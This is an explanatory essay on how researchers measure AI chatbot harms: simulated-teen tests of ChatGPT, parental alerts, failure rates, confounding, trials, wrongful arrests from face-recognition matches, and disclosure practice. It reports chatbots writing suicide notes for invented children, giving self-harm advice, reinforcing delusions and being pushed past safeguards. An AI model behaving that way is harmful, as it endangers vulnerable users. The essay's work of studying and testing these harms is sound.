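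Raw agreement can overstate how well graders agree, because some agreement happens by chance. If two graders each call 20% of replies harmful at random, they will agree 68% of the time (0.2² + 0.8²). If graders with those same rates agree on 90% of replies, their kappa is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.69, which is respectable, but they still disagree on 10% of replies.

Models can grade far more conversations than people can, but they may favour replies that resemble their own. Weilnhammer and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 as the main grader, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also played the users, came out safest. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then regraded everything, and the two sets of overall risk scores had a correlation of 0.9. This supports the ranking of the models but doesn't show that the scores are at the right level, because two graders' scores can correlate perfectly even if one grader always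 gives two points more.

The researchers also had a model write deliberately good and bad replies, and their grader almost always distinguished them. This test was easier than it sounds, because the hard cases lie between those extremes. The lead author, a psychiatrist, also reviewed a random 15% of the conversations, and the University of Oxford describes the final study's agreement with clinicians as substantial. A better check would use clinicians from outside the team who don't know which model wrote which reply.

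### ChatGPT for Teens before and after its launch

The Institute tested ChatGPT from 13 July to 17 August 2026 and again from 25 August to 28 September. Most of its measures of crisis support got worse:

| Share of replies to the 201 crisis prompts that included | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any of the resources the testers looked for | 77% | 74% |
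| Advice to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

By the gap formula in the previous section, hotline referrals fell by 10 points, give or take 9, and resources of any kind fell by 3 points, give or take 8. The second fall could easily be chance. The formula is rough here, since both rounds used the same prompts and some prompts formed sequences. The changes within topics were much larger, so something in the product evidently changed. Replies to depression prompts named a hotline 63% of the time before the launch and 3% after it, while for substance use the share rose from 4% to 58%.

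The teen mode may not have caused the change in replies. As the Institute acknowledges, OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two periods. Running the same prompts on adult accounts in both periods would have helped, because a similar change in the replies to adults would point to the model.

The Institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. Missing a 95% threshold for recognising crises in any of the gravest categories was enough to bring down the safety score, so the rating is not an average. ChatGPT missed that threshold for suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and psychosis and mania. The Institute also found that ChatGPT generally did not help with self-harm or extreme dieting, and the clinicians found much of its advice sound. Its main fault was that it too often failed to direct a teenager to help, but a parent who reads only the rating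 might assume that it hands out dangerous instructions.

Prompts that don't call for a crisis resource are a useful control, because a chatbot could otherwise get full marks by giving everyone a hotline number. None of the Institute's 30 prompts about ADHD called for one, but ChatGPT provided a resource for 27. If "resource" included advice to see a doctor, some of these replies were probably reasonable.

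The homework tests show why researchers should measure outcomes as well as check that promised features appear. OpenAI had promised reminders that would steer students towards a tutoring mode. With that mode off, a reminder appeared in 91% of runs, and ChatGPT then completed the assignment in all 80.

### The test of alerts to parents

Parents who link their account to their teenager's can receive an alert when OpenAI's systems detect a serious danger. To see what triggers an alert, the Institute opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent account and played four teenagers in crisis over suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All contained explicit disclosures, but the parent accounts received no alerts.

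Two accounts with weeks of history did produce alerts. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts from one account, including 541 that called for a crisis resource. They received two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. After the launch, they sent 450 prompts from another account, including 251 that called for a resource, and received two alerts, both within an hour of testing on those topics. The Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history and not on how serious a message is.

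After seeing a draft, OpenAI replied that two accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts work. This could explain the same pattern more simply, since the accounts that produced alerts had been in use for weeks. The Institute answered that some of its new accounts had been linked for longer than three hours, but it did not say how many. Given that none produced alerts, the true alert rate could be as high as 22% if there were 12 such accounts, or 53% if there were only four. Two of the four invented teenagers had eating disorders, for which OpenAI switched on alerts only on 10 September, partway through the second test period.

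The test is good evidence that a parent who has just linked an account may hear nothing, but weak evidence of why. A better test would link all the accounts, use half for homework and half for sensitive topics over several weeks, and then make the same disclosure from each. OpenAI's reply doesn't fully excuse the product, because the company mentioned the three-hour delay on its help page only after the Institute's review, and a parent who links an account out of worry one evening would expect the link to work that evening.

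A general weakness of simulated users is that their accounts are new. The Institute also tested whether ChatGPT would detect that an account registered to a 19-year-old belonged to a child. Testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, and ChatGPT even acknowledged that the user was 13, but the account never switched to the teen mode. OpenAI's age prediction partly uses an account's age and patterns of use, so it might do better with a real child's year-old account, but that would not help a child who signed up a week ago.

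### What a 41% failure rate means

In November 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) published *Safety Not Found*, for which its researchers posed as children on ChatGPT. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), which gets the group's name wrong, reports that 41% of the replies were harmful, rising to 82% when researchers tried to bypass the safeguards. It also says that ChatGPT failed to alert parents in almost all cases, while Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) says that alerts varied across four countries. The three-hour delay also matters for the result on alerts.

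Newsroom America doesn't report how many prompts were used or who graded the replies. The margin of error would be 12 points either way with 60 independent replies and under 3 points with 1,200. The 41% is the share of replies to the researchers' chosen prompts that went wrong. A larger sample would make that figure more precise, but it still wouldn't measure the share of children who received a dangerous reply or came to harm.

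Suppose a chatbot fails on 60% of requests for dangerous help, on 10% of messages that hint at distress, and never on anything else. Two researchers each send it 1,000 prompts, one concentrating on dangerous subjects and the other copying the mix that teenagers send.

| Kind of prompt | Failure rate | First researcher's prompts | Failures | Second researcher's prompts | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
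| Requests for dangerous help | 60% | 650 | 390 | 10 | 6 |
| Hints of distress | 10% | 200 | 20 | 40 | 4 |
| Everything else | 0% | 150 | 0 | 950 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **1,000** | **410 (41%)** | **1,000** | **10 (1%)** |

The product is the same in both tests, and both percentages are correct. The 1% is not a harm rate either. If 100,000 teenagers send 100 prompts each, 1% of the replies is 100,000 failures. Each teenager could get one bad reply, or 5,000 teenagers in crisis could send all the sensitive prompts and get 20 bad replies each, while the rest get none. To calculate a harm rate, a researcher would also need to know how many of those teenagers were hurt by a bad reply, which tests with simulated users can't measure.

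Stamatis and colleagues' results show how much the choice of prompts matters. GPT-5 directly answered 30 questions about suicide 54% of the time, with each question asked 100 times. It never directly answered the questions that clinicians had rated the most dangerous, and always directly answered those they had rated the safest. Answering a safe question is usually the right thing to do, but the paper's summary includes the 54% in a range for "enabling or harmful content". Ash directly answered the same questions 11% of the time, partly because it did so for the safest ones only 5% of the time, which might frustrate someone who needed information to help a friend.

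The researchers then examined 20,000 real conversations between Ash and users who had agreed to this use of their data. In three of them, someone mentioned self-harm and Ash offered no crisis resources. That is 0.015% of all the conversations, or 0.38% of the roughly 790 that a model had flagged as possibly about suicide or self-harm. By contrast, Ash had given harmful answers to 8% to 10% of test prompts about eating disorders and drugs.

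This gap between tests and real use is probably exaggerated. The tests examined Ash's model alone, while real users were also protected by a separate safety system. The tests counted a harmful or direct answer as a failure, but the review of real use counted only a missing crisis resource, so Ash could offer a helpline, give bad advice and still pass. Psychologists also never saw conversations that both the safety system and the grading model had missed. Slingshot AI had a commercial reason to prefer the lower number, but its basic point holds because ordinary conversations contain far fewer dangerous requests than a test does.

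Tests can also make a product look safer than it is, because a ten-message test is a poor imitation of a teenager confiding in a chatbot every night for months.

According to Newsroom America, ChatGPT gave the Center's simulated children dangerous advice about self-harm and wrote a farewell letter for one of them. This seems to conflict with the Institute's statement that ChatGPT generally didn't help with self-harm. Both accounts could be accurate if the Center asked more leading questions or counted more kinds of replies as harmful. Each group could test this explanation by running the other's prompts and applying the other's grading rules.

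In 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) tested ChatGPT with three simulated 13-year-olds. *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025) reports that they received dangerous advice within minutes, and the Associated Press reported that the Center had classed more than half of 1,200 replies as dangerous. Stamatis and colleagues at Slingshot AI later gave 30 of the Center's prompts to newer OpenAI models and used a different grader. They found harmful content in 54% of answers about eating disorders and 45% of those about drugs. They used the programming interface, so the models had no registered age to go by. The result suggests that the Center's 2025 grading was not idiosyncratic, though Slingshot AI competes with ChatGPT for people seeking support.

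A failure rate on a fixed set of prompts is best used to compare chatbots, or versions of the same chatbot. The Center argues that "the stakes are too high for safeguards to fail even once". By that standard, a single transcript is enough to establish failure, and the percentage hardly matters. But every general chatbot fails that standard, so parents and regulators cannot use it to tell which is safer or whether an update helped.

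It would be useful to give the same simulated child a search engine for the same length of time, to show how much the chatbot adds. Newser's *Watchdog Slams 'Ineffective' ChatGPT Guardrails for Teens* reports that Imran Ahmed, who heads the Center, accepts that much of the information is available through ordinary searches but says that a chatbot turns it into a plan for one person.

### Posing as a child

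These tests involve lying about age and pretending to be in crisis. The main justification is that the alternatives are worse. Nobody could ethically ask distressed 13-year-olds to find out whether a chatbot will give them dangerous advice, and by the time real transcripts are available, somebody may have been hurt. Transluce also points out that simulated users can repeat the same conversation with different models, which real people cannot do.

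Simulated users mostly deceive software, but a convincing crisis might lead a company's staff, or even the emergency services, to look for a child who doesn't exist. To reduce this risk, researchers can link test accounts only to parent accounts they control, keep a record of every account, and tell the company at once if a person tries to intervene. Researchers also need to look after their own staff. Ahmed said he began to cry while reading the suicide notes that ChatGPT had written for an invented girl.

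Publishing everything is risky here because some replies contain dangerous instructions that readers could follow, though full publication would normally make a study more trustworthy. A reasonable compromise is to publish the profiles, settings, grading rules and counts, and to show the dangerous replies only to the company and to researchers who agree to keep them private. There is little reason to withhold conversations whose prompts don't seek dangerous instructions. Weilnhammer and colleagues told their simulated users not to ask for such instructions, and released the conversations publicly.

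### When the product changes before publication

Companies can answer almost any study by saying that the product has since changed. After the Center's 2025 test, OpenAI said it was still improving how ChatGPT could "identify and respond appropriately in sensitive situations", Newser reported. Outsiders can check such promises about later versions by running the old prompts again.

The evidence so far partly supports OpenAI. Transluce found that the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of its simulated conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and two other older models. In the same tests, the newest models almost never encouraged or assisted suicide, although they sometimes helped with creative writing that seemed to be about the user's own death. Weilnhammer and colleagues also found that newer models were safer, except for Grok. But hotline referrals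 fell after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, which shows that an update can make some things worse, so a company's statement that it has updated a model is not evidence that the problem is fixed.

Academic publication is slow by comparison. Weilnhammer and colleagues released the first version of their study in February 2026, the same month OpenAI retired GPT-4o, one of the nine models they had tested. The study appeared in Nature Medicine on 7 August, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*. The study's method and its finding about long conversations remain useful, but its scores for individual models are mostly out of date.

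A chatbot's version can even change during a test. During one simulated psychotic crisis, ChatGPT interrupted to ask the Institute's tester which of two replies was better, saying this was feedback on "a new version of ChatGPT". The tester may therefore no longer have been using the same product as other teenagers. Researchers can limit the problem by spreading each set of prompts over several accounts and days, so that one experiment by the company doesn't affect all the results.

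The tests can also change the product. According to the Institute, OpenAI trains its models on teenagers' conversations by default, so a test on default settings might end up in the training data. Later versions could then do well on those prompts without being safer in general. A careful team would hold back some prompts, then run both sets shortly before publication. If the chatbot passes the original prompts but fails the held-back ones, the company has probably corrected its responses to specific prompts without fixing the underlying problem.

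## Showing that an AI system caused the harm

Tests with simulated users can find bad outputs, such as a chatbot's dangerous reply, but not bad outcomes, such as a user's injury. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on relationships with chatbots, describes an experiment in which researchers sent more than 1,000 crisis messages to five companion apps and classified more than half of the replies as unhelpful or risky. To show that a system caused an injury, researchers have to establish that its output changed what somebody did or felt, and that the injury would not have happened otherwise.

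Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, separate the steps with a formula:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given failure) × average severity of the harm

Suppose face recognition software gives police 1,000 false matches a year. If 5% of them lead to an arrest, police arrest 50 innocent people. If detectives first check where each suspect was at the time and the share falls to 0.5%, police arrest five, although the software fails just as often. This calculation assumes that harm happens only after a failure. That assumption suits face recognition better than chatbots, whose replies can together cause harm even if each one looks acceptable.

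### Wrongful arrests

Records often let outsiders trace the whole chain from a false match to an arrest. Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), reconstruct the case of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother from Oklahoma:

1. In December 2019 and January 2020, somebody impersonated account holders at banks in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars.
2. A bank investigator sent a camera image to an email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through face recognition software and replied with Williams's name and photograph.
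3. The investigator told police in one county that software had identified her, and told the other two only that she had been "recognized".
4. Detectives compared the photographs, thought they looked alike and obtained warrants. They did not check whether Williams had been in Maryland.
5. In June 2021, guards at a military base in Oklahoma found the warrants and detained her. She spent six months in jail and lost her job.

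Nothing else connected Williams to the thefts, so without the match the police would almost certainly never have looked for her. The match was therefore a cause of her arrest, and so was the detectives' failure to check it. In November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith considered a similar combination in a Kentucky suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested over a fraudulent cheque. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Meredith wrote that the constitution forbids an arrest based only on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI. He also saw "good reason" to think that the detective would not have got a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the ruling only lets the suit go ahead.

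A witness who picks face recognition software's match from a set of photographs does not independently confirm it, because the software finds people who look like the suspect, and an innocent lookalike will stand out among random faces. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to such line-ups. One witness picked out Robert Dillon, whom Florida police accused of trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. The police did not tell the court that an employee had called the suspect a "regular" there, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026).

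Yu and Wessler listed 14 wrongful arrests in the United States, and by June 2026 the ACLU counted 15. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine as of March. All these figures are minimums. Osorio is not on the list of 14, and Kentucky is not among the ten states that the ACLU named in June. Nobody has published the number of searches, which is needed to calculate a harm rate.

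Most of the people on record as wrongly arrested are Black, and the cause of that pattern is less clear than the cause of any single arrest. Yu and Wessler cite studies that found more false matches for people of colour. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* notes that the top-ranked algorithms now show very small differences between groups. The pattern could also reflect whom the police search for, whose photographs they hold or which software they bought. To separate these explanations, researchers would need records of the searches that led to no arrest.

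### What individual chatbot cases can show

Psychological harm is harder to trace, because distress usually has several causes, no official records why it got worse, and no laboratory test can show why someone died by suicide. The chatbot case most like a wrongful arrest is a lawsuit that the parents of a woman with epilepsy filed against OpenAI in October 2026. It alleges that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off her anti-seizure medication before she died, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Stopping such drugs is known to cause seizures. The chat log, pharmacy records and a post-mortem could show whether ChatGPT gave her the schedule, whether she followed it and what killed her.

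A chat log can settle some questions, such as who raised the subject of suicide first and whether the chatbot discouraged the user from telling anyone, but it won't show what was happening at school or at home. Doctors' case reports supply some of that history. In 2025 the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot. Her logs showed the chatbot encouraging the belief. She recovered after treatment in hospital, then relapsed three months later.

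In drug safety, if a symptom disappears when a patient stops taking a drug and returns when she restarts it, that is strong evidence that the drug caused it. But this woman was short of sleep and taking prescription stimulants when she first fell ill. Before the relapse, she had stopped her antipsychotic medication, restarted the stimulants and continued to use chatbots heavily, so we cannot separate the chatbot's effect from the other possible causes. The review *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* calls the evidence on psychosis sparse.

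Collecting more cases doesn't solve the problem if they were all selected in the same way. More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists told the New York Times about their experiences with patients who used chatbots, and these were overwhelmingly negative, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026). But people whom a chatbot helped may never need to see a psychiatrist. Newspapers are even more selective. Chung and colleagues (2026) found that press reports concentrate on severe outcomes, especially suicides of young people, and concluded that these reports cannot establish cause. The team's article in Stuff (2026) gives the sample as 71 news articles about 36 cases. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* reports that the crisis in those cases came anywhere from less than 48 hours to months after chatbot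 use began, which is weaker evidence of a common cause than a typical delay would have been.

### Court filings

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the two sides draw opposite conclusions from the same conversations. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide to Adam Raine 1,275 times, about six times as often as he mentioned it, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI responded in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he had bypassed its safeguards.

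Both descriptions of the log could be accurate. The figure of 1,275 counts warnings and encouragement together, since a reply that recommends a suicide helpline also mentions suicide. A reader would need the replies sorted by what ChatGPT told him to do. Even then, the log could not show whether he would have lived if ChatGPT had ended the conversations or alerted his parents.

In January 2026 the chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits by several families on undisclosed terms. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024, brought one of the suits. A settlement is weak evidence that a product caused harm, because a company may pay to avoid bad publicity or to keep its documents out of court. Researchers sometimes overlook this. Williams and Scurrell (2026) write in the introduction to *The Watchtower Imperative* that a 14-year-old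 died in February 2024 after an AI companion "cultivated dependency and ignored suicidal ideation", but later describe such effects as alleged.

More suits have followed. In June, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). In October, the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. The number of suits depends on how many families suspect a chatbot caused harm and find a lawyer, so it is a poor measure of how often they are right.

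### Surveys and the problem of confounding

Surveys can reach people who never go to a court or a clinic. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively in the first survey tended to do so in the second, when intensive users also spent less time with other people and had lower well-being. The link from early use through later use to well-being was weak. Early use one standard deviation (a measure of spread) higher was associated, through later use, with well-being 0.03 standard deviations lower.

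The researchers measured later use, time with other people and later well-being in the same survey, so they cannot tell which came first. Someone who feels low may stay at home and talk to a chatbot. The 63% who did not return may also have fared differently from those who did.

Another possible explanation is confounding, where some other factor affects both the use of a product and the outcome. For example, people in distress may use chatbots more and also be more likely to reach a crisis. In a survey of 404 regular users of AI companions, 12% said they were drawn to the apps to cope with loneliness, according to the MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?*. In an invented example, people in distress have a 6% risk of a crisis and everyone else has a 1% risk. If people in distress are more likely to use a chatbot, its users will have a higher rate of crises than non-users, even if the chatbot has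 no effect on anyone.

| | People | In distress | Crises among people in distress | Crises among others | All crises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 1,000 | 400 | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Light users | 1,000 | 100 | 6 | 9 | 15 |

Heavy users have twice the risk of light users (a risk ratio, or RR, of 2) only because more of them were already in distress. If researchers had measured distress, they could have compared distressed heavy users with distressed light users and found no difference in risk.

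For factors that nobody measured, Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed the E-value in 2017. Suppose a hidden factor is *a* times as common among heavy users as among light users and multiplies the risk of the outcome by *b*. The largest risk ratio that it can produce alone is

(a × b) / (a + b − 1)

If *a* and *b* are both equal to E, this becomes E²/(2E − 1). Setting that equal to the observed risk ratio and solving for E gives

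E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 2, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. A hidden factor linked equally strongly to use and outcome could explain the whole result only if its risk ratio with each were at least 3.4. Distress, with ratios of 4 and 6, explains the whole result in the table.

One link can be weaker if the other is stronger, which matters for suicide because some of its risk factors are very strong. A factor that multiplies the risk by 20 needs to be only about 2.1 times as common among heavy users to produce a risk ratio of 2. An E-value of 3.4 is therefore not very reassuring in a suicide study without good data on earlier suicidal thoughts. Researchers should also give the E-value for the end of the 95% interval closer to 1. If that end is 1.2, the E-value is only 1.7.

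A risk ratio (RR) of 2 also matters in court. If the link is entirely causal, half of heavy users' crises would not have happened without heavy use, since that share is (RR − 1)/RR. American civil courts generally ask whether something was more likely than not the cause, so experts in cases about toxic chemicals often dispute whether the risk ratio exceeds 2. In a chatbot case, if confounding inflated a measured risk ratio of 2 even slightly, the true ratio would be below 2.

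### Trials

Random assignment controls confounding only for the factors researchers assign. In a joint trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open topics.

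The best-known result of the trial is that participants who talked to the chatbot for longer ended it lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after adjustment for their scores at the start. The paper's heading uses the word "impacts" for the link between daily use and loneliness, but participants chose how long to talk, with daily averages from 1 to 28 minutes, so this result is open to the same confounding as a survey. The two preregistered research questions, listed in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), were about voice and topic. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but everyone used ChatGPT, so the fall could have had another cause, such as the season.

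Voice users ended up slightly less lonely than text users after the researchers adjusted for time spent. But the assigned mode had affected the time spent, which was 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Adjusting for something that the treatment changed can reintroduce the confounding that random assignment removes, so the paper should have given the unadjusted comparison equal prominence.

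Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a chatbot that acted more or less eager to form a relationship. They made these versions by altering the internal workings of an open model. Participants talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes each weekday for four weeks. Compared with the colder versions, the warmer ones increased people's sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points on a 100-point scale, but had no discernible effect on emotional health (the 95% interval extended 0.05 standard deviations in either direction).

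About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency, though it is not a diagnosis. This pattern was about 4 percentage points more common among people who got a warm version of the chatbot than among those who got a cold one. That is one extra person for every 23 who got the warm version, a figure called the "number needed to harm". Another 1,506 people had just one conversation, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them, so the effect of regular use remains uncertain.

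A trial with a group that used no chatbot comes closer to answering that. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to either talk to the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. It found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. With about 90 people per group, a simple comparison has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 standard deviations, so the trial could easily have missed a small effect.

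None of these trials could detect a change in suicides. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, or roughly one in 100,000 over four weeks. By the rule of thumb used earlier for the taxi study, a trial would need more than 2 million people per group to detect even a doubling of that rate. So a chatbot could be contributing to some deaths even though these trials found no average effect on well-being.

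*The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (Dupré, 2026) reports on a paper in JMIR Mental Health that links extensive chatbot use to "severe negative outcomes", including suicidal acts. Dupré writes that the paper draws on existing research, and a review cannot remove confounding from the studies it summarises, so it does not support the headline's wording that chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm. A review can show that clinicians, journalists and survey researchers report similar problems, which is a good reason to run better studies.

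### Severity and net harm

Health economists often compare deaths with illness by counting lost years of healthy life. A death at 16 counts as about 60 lost years. The Global Burden of Disease study counts a year of mild depression as 0.145 lost years and a year of mild anxiety as 0.03. On that scale, one such death equals about 410 people being mildly depressed for a year, or 2,000 being mildly anxious.

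Suppose an app with 10 million users causes five such deaths, or 300 lost years, and also makes one user in 1,000 mildly unwell for three months. Those 10,000 people lose 75 years in total if they are anxious, which is less than the deaths, but about 360 years if they are depressed, which is more. Many people also reject the idea that enough mild harm can outweigh a death. A study should report deaths and mild harms separately, and show its weights beside any total.

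An account of a product's harms should also include its benefits, because a chatbot that causes some crises may prevent others. In a 2024 survey by Bethanie Maples and colleagues, 30 of 1,006 students who used Replika said that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. This evidence has no comparison group and relies on what users believe, so it calls for as much caution as a family's belief that a chatbot caused a death. A 2025 trial by Michael Heinz and colleagues provides better evidence. It compared adults who used a therapy chatbot with others on a waiting list, 210 people in all, and the chatbot users improved more. But specialists had built the chatbot and staff monitored the conversations, so the trial doesn't show that a general product like ChatGPT would have the same effect.

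Users' own judgments about whether an AI system helped or harmed them can be hard to interpret. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study, a woman said that she took her medication more reliably because her AI partner encouraged her. A man stopped medication and therapy after his AI companion helped him manage stress. He thought this was an improvement, but a study would need to follow his health to know whether it was. An AI system can also help one part of a person's life and harm another. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, describes research suggesting that companions can improve mental health but may damage relationships with other people.

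An app's net benefit depends on what it is compared with. If an app prevents 50 suicides and causes ten, it saves 40 lives compared with no app. If a redesigned version would prevent the same 50 and cause only two, the existing design leads to eight more deaths than the redesign would. The company's claim that the app saves 40 lives and its critics' claim that the design causes eight avoidable deaths can both be true.

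### Prior illness, misuse and design

Companies often argue that the person was already ill. The illness might have led to the harm even without the chatbot, or it might have made the chatbot more dangerous to that person. *Technological folie à deux* argues that a chatbot's flattery and role-play may reinforce false beliefs in people whose illness already makes such beliefs hard to correct. In July 2026 a man with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had driven him deeper into delusions that he shared with it, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. If he is right, his illness and ChatGPT both contributed to the harm.

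OpenAI's argument about misuse is stronger when a user worked hard to get round the safeguards. Critics reply that companies should expect people in crisis to do this. OpenAI publishes an estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal intent, so it is hard for it to argue that such conversations are unforeseeable. Critics also blame the way chatbots are designed. Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking behaviour increased in chatbots released between 2023 and 2025, and that the typical 2025 model was fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment in their trial. This supports the claim that design affects attachment, though the trial did not find damage to participants' health.

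| Dispute | Evidence that would favour the company | Evidence that would favour the critics |
|---|---|---|
| Prior illness | Medical records show the same decline before heavy use began | The decline followed heavy use, and similar patients who used the chatbot less did better |
| Misuse | Dangerous replies came only after determined attempts to evade safeguards | Ordinary messages produced them, or internal documents predicted the evasion |
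| Benefits | People at risk do better with the chatbot than with other available help | They do no better, or a safer version helps them as much |
| Design | Removing a feature at random leaves the number of crises unchanged | Crises become rarer when the company removes it |

OpenAI is best placed to get most of this evidence. It has hundreds of millions of users, so it could give a new safeguard to a random half of accounts a few weeks before the rest and study millions of people, which an academic trial cannot do. It would have to link accounts to health records, with users' consent, and should let outsiders register the analysis before the results come in. Holding back a safeguard that already works would be unethical, but companies often release changes in stages anyway, and choosing the first group at random need not delay the release to everyone else.

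## Publishing findings and what companies do next

Researchers who have found a harm can tell the company privately, report it to a regulator or publish it.

| Route | When it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private notice | Strangers could exploit the flaw, for example to get round a safety filter | The company may do nothing, and people it has already harmed may never find out |
| Report to a regulator | The company has probably broken a law, and proving it takes internal records | An investigation can take years, and the regulator may keep the result confidential |
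| Full publication | Users can protect themselves once they know, or several products share the fault | Mistakes spread fast, the company may sue, and some readers may copy the misuse |

Researchers can also combine these routes. Someone who finds that a chatbot gives crash diets to children with eating disorders could allow the company two weeks to respond, send the evidence to a regulator and then publish.

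### How much warning to give

Security researchers use a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. They report a flaw to the company privately, allow a fixed time for a repair, and then publish the flaw even if the company hasn't fixed it. Google's Project Zero normally allows 90 days, and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University allows 45. The deadline matters because a company that can postpone publication has less reason to hurry. The Algorithmic Justice League has published a report on what people who look for algorithmic harms can learn from this practice.

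A long wait before publishing is harder to justify when nobody can exploit the finding. Criminals can use an unrepaired security hole, but they gain nothing from learning that a product misclassifies dark-skinned women. In such cases, advance notice mainly gives the company a chance to point out mistakes, and two or three weeks should be enough for that. The Youth AI Safety Institute learned about the three-hour delay in ChatGPT's parental alerts by showing OpenAI a draft.

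A company that learns of findings before publication can prepare a rebuttal, threaten to sue, or fix only the examples it has seen. Researchers should therefore finish testing and store their evidence before they contact the company, and describe the results without sharing every prompt. Publishing without notice makes sense if the company has a record of suing its critics, or if the harm is severe and people could avoid it as soon as they knew about it. However, researchers who do this may lose safe harbor protection, since some safe harbors require notice.

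For Gender Shades, Buolamwini and Gebru followed a process similar to the one security researchers use to disclose vulnerabilities. On 19 December 2017 they sent the paper to Microsoft, IBM and Face++ with the companies' names removed. The New York Times named the companies when it reported the results 52 days later, on 9 February 2018. When Buolamwini presented the paper at a conference that month, she included results for a new version of IBM's system that the company had just released.

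### Whether to name the company

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, argue for naming several companies at once. Customers cannot act on a result about an unnamed company, and a company named alone can wait for the story to pass. When rivals appear in the same table, each must worry that the others will improve first. Polite requests seem to achieve less. Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that very few companies had signed her group's pledge on responsible face analysis, and that many prominent ones had declined.

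Naming products can also mislead customers. Researchers tend to test products that are popular or easy to get, so a customer who stops using a named product may switch to a worse one that nobody has tested. A report should explain how the researchers chose the products and list the main competitors they left out. If the sample is too small to tell the products apart, the report can name them without ranking them.

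### Evidence, victims and misuse

Readers need the test items, settings, dates, scoring rules and counts to recalculate the main figure. For a dangerous technique, a report can describe the kind of weakness and how often the technique works, but withhold the exact wording until the company has fixed the weakness or the deadline has passed. For example, a report can warn everyone that a tool will undress people in photographs if a user asks in plain English, without publishing a ranked list of the phrases that work best, which would mostly help people who want to do it.

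People whose stories appear in a report should see the passage about them before publication and have a deadline for withdrawing. Removing someone's name may not hide their identity if the report still gives their age, town and employer. Buolamwini avoided some of these problems in Gender Shades by using photographs of members of parliament, who are public figures. The photographs were on government websites, with few restrictions on their use.

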